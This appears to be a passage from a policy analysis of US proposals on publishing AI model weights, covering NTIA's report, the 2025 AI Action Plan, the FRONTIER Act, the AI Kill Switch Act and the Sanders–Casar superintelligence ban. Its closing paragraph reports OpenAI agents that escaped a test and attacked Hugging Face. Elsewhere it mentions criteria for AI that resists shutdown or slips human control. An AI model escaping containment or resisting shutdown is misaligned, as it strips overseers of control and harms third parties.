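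Gladstone's plan and the Center for AI Policy's bill both appeared the following year, so neither is a likely source. A more likely source is the hearing that Blumenthal and Hawley held in May 2023, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an agency to license the most capable models. This fits Green-Lowe's complaint that safety advocates had no bill to offer that spring.

In April 2024 four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, came closer to regulating publication. They proposed a framework to guard against extreme biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. A developer would need a licence to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the licence would determine how widely the developer could share it. A low-risk model might be licensed for open-source release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

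The Center for AI Policy had announced its own permit bill a week earlier. That left Senate staff very little time to copy it, though the Center had put the text online in March. The senators also differed from the Center on open release, giving it as an example of something a licence could allow, whereas the Center's criteria made approval unlikely.

In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for the same four dangers. Green-Lowe's description of an edit that gave a safety office more power fits this bill, but also fits others. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

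### Two administrations' answers

In the executive branch, meanwhile, NTIA's *Recommendations*, part of its July 2024 report, found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights at the time or to rule out doing so later. The possible restrictions it described included forbidding all public access to a model, allowing access only through a hosted service, requiring a licence before release, and making platforms keep restricted weights off their sites. NTIA thought these measures would burden open-weight development so heavily that officials should have significant evidence of risk before imposing them. An early prohibition would also make that evidence harder to gather, because researchers learn about the risks by studying open models.

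NTIA wanted officials to monitor specific dangers. For each one, they would choose an early sign, a threshold and a set of possible responses. Many of the early signs would come from closed models, since open-weight models tend to acquire the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway".

AISI's later estimate gives officials four to seven months to act on hacking risks, which is enough only if they already have the staff and legal power to do so. NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to respond to many of the risks, and left open whether export-control law would be enough or Congress would have to legislate.

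The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took a firmer position. According to AGORA's copy, whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government should create a supportive environment for open models. The plan says startups can use such models without depending on one supplier, and businesses and public bodies can use them on data too sensitive to send to an outside company. It adds that open models could become worldwide standards, which gave the administration a geopolitical reason to want the leading ones to be American.

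A year after NTIA advised keeping a restriction possible, the plan gave it the job of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. But the plan is only a statement of policy. Officials still discussed limits on Chinese open-weight models in 2026, and Congress could still pass a restriction.

### Compulsory tests without a licence

Two months after the Action Plan, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill dropped the licence and would instead have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for the most advanced systems. Developers could not deploy such a system without taking part.

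The bill treats publication as deployment, which the text on Congress.wiki defines as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". A company that published a covered model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day, but its executives would not face prison.

Developers would have to hand over materials the department asked for, which could include the weights. But the bill does not appear to let the department stop a developer that takes part from releasing a model that does badly in the tests. The programme would mainly give Congress evidence for a later law, much as NTIA had recommended, except that companies would have to cooperate.

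The sponsors have not publicly tied the bill to any of the five groups' plans. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists two cosponsors, one from each party, and no action since the Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do about weights

The *FRONTIER Act*, a US House bill, deals with weights in more detail. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* describes how the bill grew out of their Great American AI Act, a draft they released for public comment in June.

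The bill would let a developer publish a model without permission, but the developer would have to post a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments before or when deploying it. Deployment includes making a model available for "use, modification, copying", which covers published weights. A company that had been selling access to a model and later published it might need a second report, because the bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" when the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

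Large developers would also have to register before developing or deploying a frontier model. They would pay a fee and file only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing regulator, officials could not reject the filing on the grounds that a model was dangerous. A company that failed to file would owe $10,000 a day.

Large developers would have to explain how they protect "nonpublic model weights" from unauthorised transfer. The word "nonpublic" means this duty would not require them to keep weights private, a point that other security rules leave ambiguous. The rule on reporting incidents is less clear. Developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorised modification of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model. This might include cases where a developer learns that someone has removed a published model's safeguards in breach of its licence.

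The bill leaves the question of marginal risk partly unsettled. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A weapons risk counts only if the model provides help that is "not publicly available". A company that wants to publish a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 could argue that such help is already public, because anyone can download GLM-5.3. On that reading, the baseline of public help moves with every release. But another clause excludes publicly accessible information only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model. Officials could therefore reply that GLM-5.3 does not count toward the baseline.

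### Emergency orders

The bill would control publication mainly through emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's deployment after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to particular "channels of access", so the Secretary could forbid a company to publish a model's weights while still letting it sell access to the model.

A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order another 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order after a new finding. Without a renewal, the two orders could hold back a release for up to 135 days, or about four and a half months. That is close to the low end of AISI's estimate for hacking, so a foreign developer might publish something similar around the time the final order ended.

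Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to break it, could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would name the model, so the offence would not be vague. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill set a minimum of ten years for the corresponding felony.

An order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model, as well as models later trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by changing a few weights. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew about the order and acted together with them. Anyone who had downloaded the model independently could keep using and copying it.

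Officials would get the most warning about the richest companies. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed outside evaluator with continuing access to its work. The evaluator would have 72 hours to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary. A laboratory with too little revenue to count as a large developer would have no evaluator and would not have to send officials regular risk summaries. It could publish its report and its weights at the same time, so people would be copying the weights before officials had finished reading the report.

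Mowshowitz describes an early complaint that the bill would not kill open source but that a regulator could move the thresholds. Under the bill, the new official in charge could raise them but not lower them. This protects small developers, but the law would cover fewer dangerous models as training methods improved. By the estimate MIRI's team uses, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁶ in a year and fall outside the law. Gladstone and the Center for AI Policy wanted agencies that could lower their limits.

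One clause would protect publishers from improvised restrictions by making emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not respond to such a risk with export controls like those they used against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They could still restrict Chinese models on other grounds, such as spying or supply-chain security.

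### Where the bill stands

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from going further on the subjects it covers. A state could not try to reduce catastrophic risk by requiring developers to get outside certification or approval before releasing a model. That would rule out a state version of the Center for AI Policy's audit-based permits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as the kind the clause targets.

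Trahan has since changed her mind about this clause. On 19 November she released an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though she had not released the text ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

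LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the original bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even a united Democratic Party would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

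### Blocking a release and shutting down a model

Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft bill in October 2026. In his July post on open weights, Amodei had called for compulsory tests without explaining what would happen to a model that failed. Under the draft, the government could block dangerous releases. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, which relays a report by Politico, the power would apply when a model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control.

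Neither that account nor Anthropic's statement mentions open weights, but under the draft, as under SB 1047, a company would find it harder to defend publishing a dangerous model than hosting it. The draft is not a general ban on open weights, because a company could still publish a model without dangerous abilities. Anthropic would not tell Bloomberg how widely it had pitched the draft or how lawmakers had received it, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced it.

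The figures of 50 people and $1 billion match those in the FRONTIER Act, which appeared three months earlier. Anthropic did not necessarily copy them, because California's 2025 frontier AI law, the TFAIA, already used the same figures and both drafts could have taken them from there.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would have much less effect on open weights. Companies would have to be able to shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and it covers operators that offer such a system to others only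 if they earned at least $500 million from it the previous year.

A developer that gives its model away would rarely meet the revenue condition. Mowshowitz notes that the bill also applies only to hosted copies, which exempts open-weight models because nobody can shut them down. He supports the bill as a narrow measure for closed models, but expects advocates of open weights to worry that Congress will later remove the exemption. Lieu wants to pass the bill before the new Congress meets. At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

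### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law in September 2026. As they describe it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

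Their summary does not mention weights, but its definition of superintelligence could cover models that people can already download. The definition includes a system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone can "easily" modify to do so. This is a much lower standard than the usual definition. A prosecutor could argue that the best open-weight models already meet it, especially after further training. If posting weights counts as deployment, the publisher of such a model could go to prison. The other part of the definition, on systems that can plan and carry out a way to disempower humanity, would cover far fewer models.

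The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though it could not supervise the destruction of downloaded copies. The pause would affect new open-weight releases in the same way as PauseAI's, but only those from American developers.

The bill's exact wording therefore matters. On the day of the announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called the bill forthcoming, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out. By 18 November, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described it as introduced in both houses, with different criteria for superintelligence, including speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems, and continuing to run when a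 person tries to shut the system down. If meeting one criterion is enough, an open-weight model that is good at hacking could qualify even if it is mediocre at most other things.

One of the bill's cosponsors, Ro Khanna, plans a separate bill with criminal penalties for employees of AI companies who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. Depending on how Khanna defines deployment, the bill could be close to the safety groups' idea of prison terms for unauthorised releases. The penalties would not apply to a hobbyist who removed the safeguards from a downloaded copy of a model.

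Sanders and Casar make the same central demand as ControlAI's American campaign, but their announcement does not credit the group. It cites the attack on Hugging Face and the AI companies' past promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. An earlier Sanders bill in the US Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is more clearly linked to advocates. It would halt data centre construction until Congress passed an AI safety law, and its findings cite the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and its 2025 statement on superintelligence. Neither appeal proposes a law on publishing weights.

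### What travelled from the plans

The table compares the American proposals. "None public" means that no sponsor has credited any of the five groups' plans and no group has shown that it wrote any of the text.

| Proposal | Mentions weights or open release | Permit to release | Criminal penalty | Link to one of the five groups' plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's letter to Meta, 2023 | yes | no | no | none public |
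| Hawley and Blumenthal's framework, 2023 | no | licence for the developer | none proposed | none public; earlier than most of the plans |
| Romney group's framework, April 2024, and later bill | yes, in the framework | yes, in the framework | none in the framework | possible edit by the Center for AI Policy, unconfirmed |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | yes | no, but testing is compulsory | no; at least $1 million a day | none public |
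| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | yes | no, but an order can block release | up to 10 years for defying an order | none public |
| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | not in public accounts | government can block release | not in public accounts | Anthropic's own proposal |
| Sanders–Casar, 2026 | not in the summary | review process to follow the pause | up to 20 years | none public; same aim as ControlAI |

Lawmakers of both parties accepted the idea of testing powerful models, and several accepted that officials need a way to stop one in an emergency. They were less willing to adopt the safety groups' compute thresholds. The Romney framework and the FRONTIER Act use the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold from President Biden's executive order, which is a hundred times the level at which the Center for AI Policy's first bill required registration and MIRI's draft would forbid training.

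Lawmakers also changed the emergency powers. The Center wanted the president to be able to suspend permits and seize weights for up to a year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to justify each order at a hearing if the company asked for one, and a court could review the final order. These limits make abuse less likely, but the powers help only if officials learn about a planned release in time.

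The FRONTIER Act's outside evaluators resemble the auditors in the Center's 2025 bill. But the Act calls them "independent verification organizations", which suggests a different source, the non-profit Fathom, which had been promoting such bodies to state legislatures. Scott Peters, a cosponsor, thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improving the text, according to Capitol Releases, but did not name any.

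Most of the bill's other duties have a clearer origin. Mowshowitz describes its core as a federal version of the California and New York laws. Encode and Economic Security California Action, two of the three sponsors of SB 1047, also sponsored the California law. The best-documented link between safety advocates and the FRONTIER Act is therefore state legislation that left publishing weights legal.

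Congress has shown little interest in the rest of the plans. Hawley and Blumenthal dropped licensing between 2023 and 2025, and none of the main bills of 2026 revives the Romney group's licence for open release. Nor would any of them make publishing weights an offence in itself, apply strict liability to everything downloaders do, or restrict research into cheaper training methods. Of these bills, the Sanders–Casar pause comes closest to MIRI's limits on training.

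The events that moved lawmakers in 2026 help explain this. Lieu and Sanders both responded to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped a test. Those agents were running on a closed developer's computers, so an order to shut them down could still have worked.
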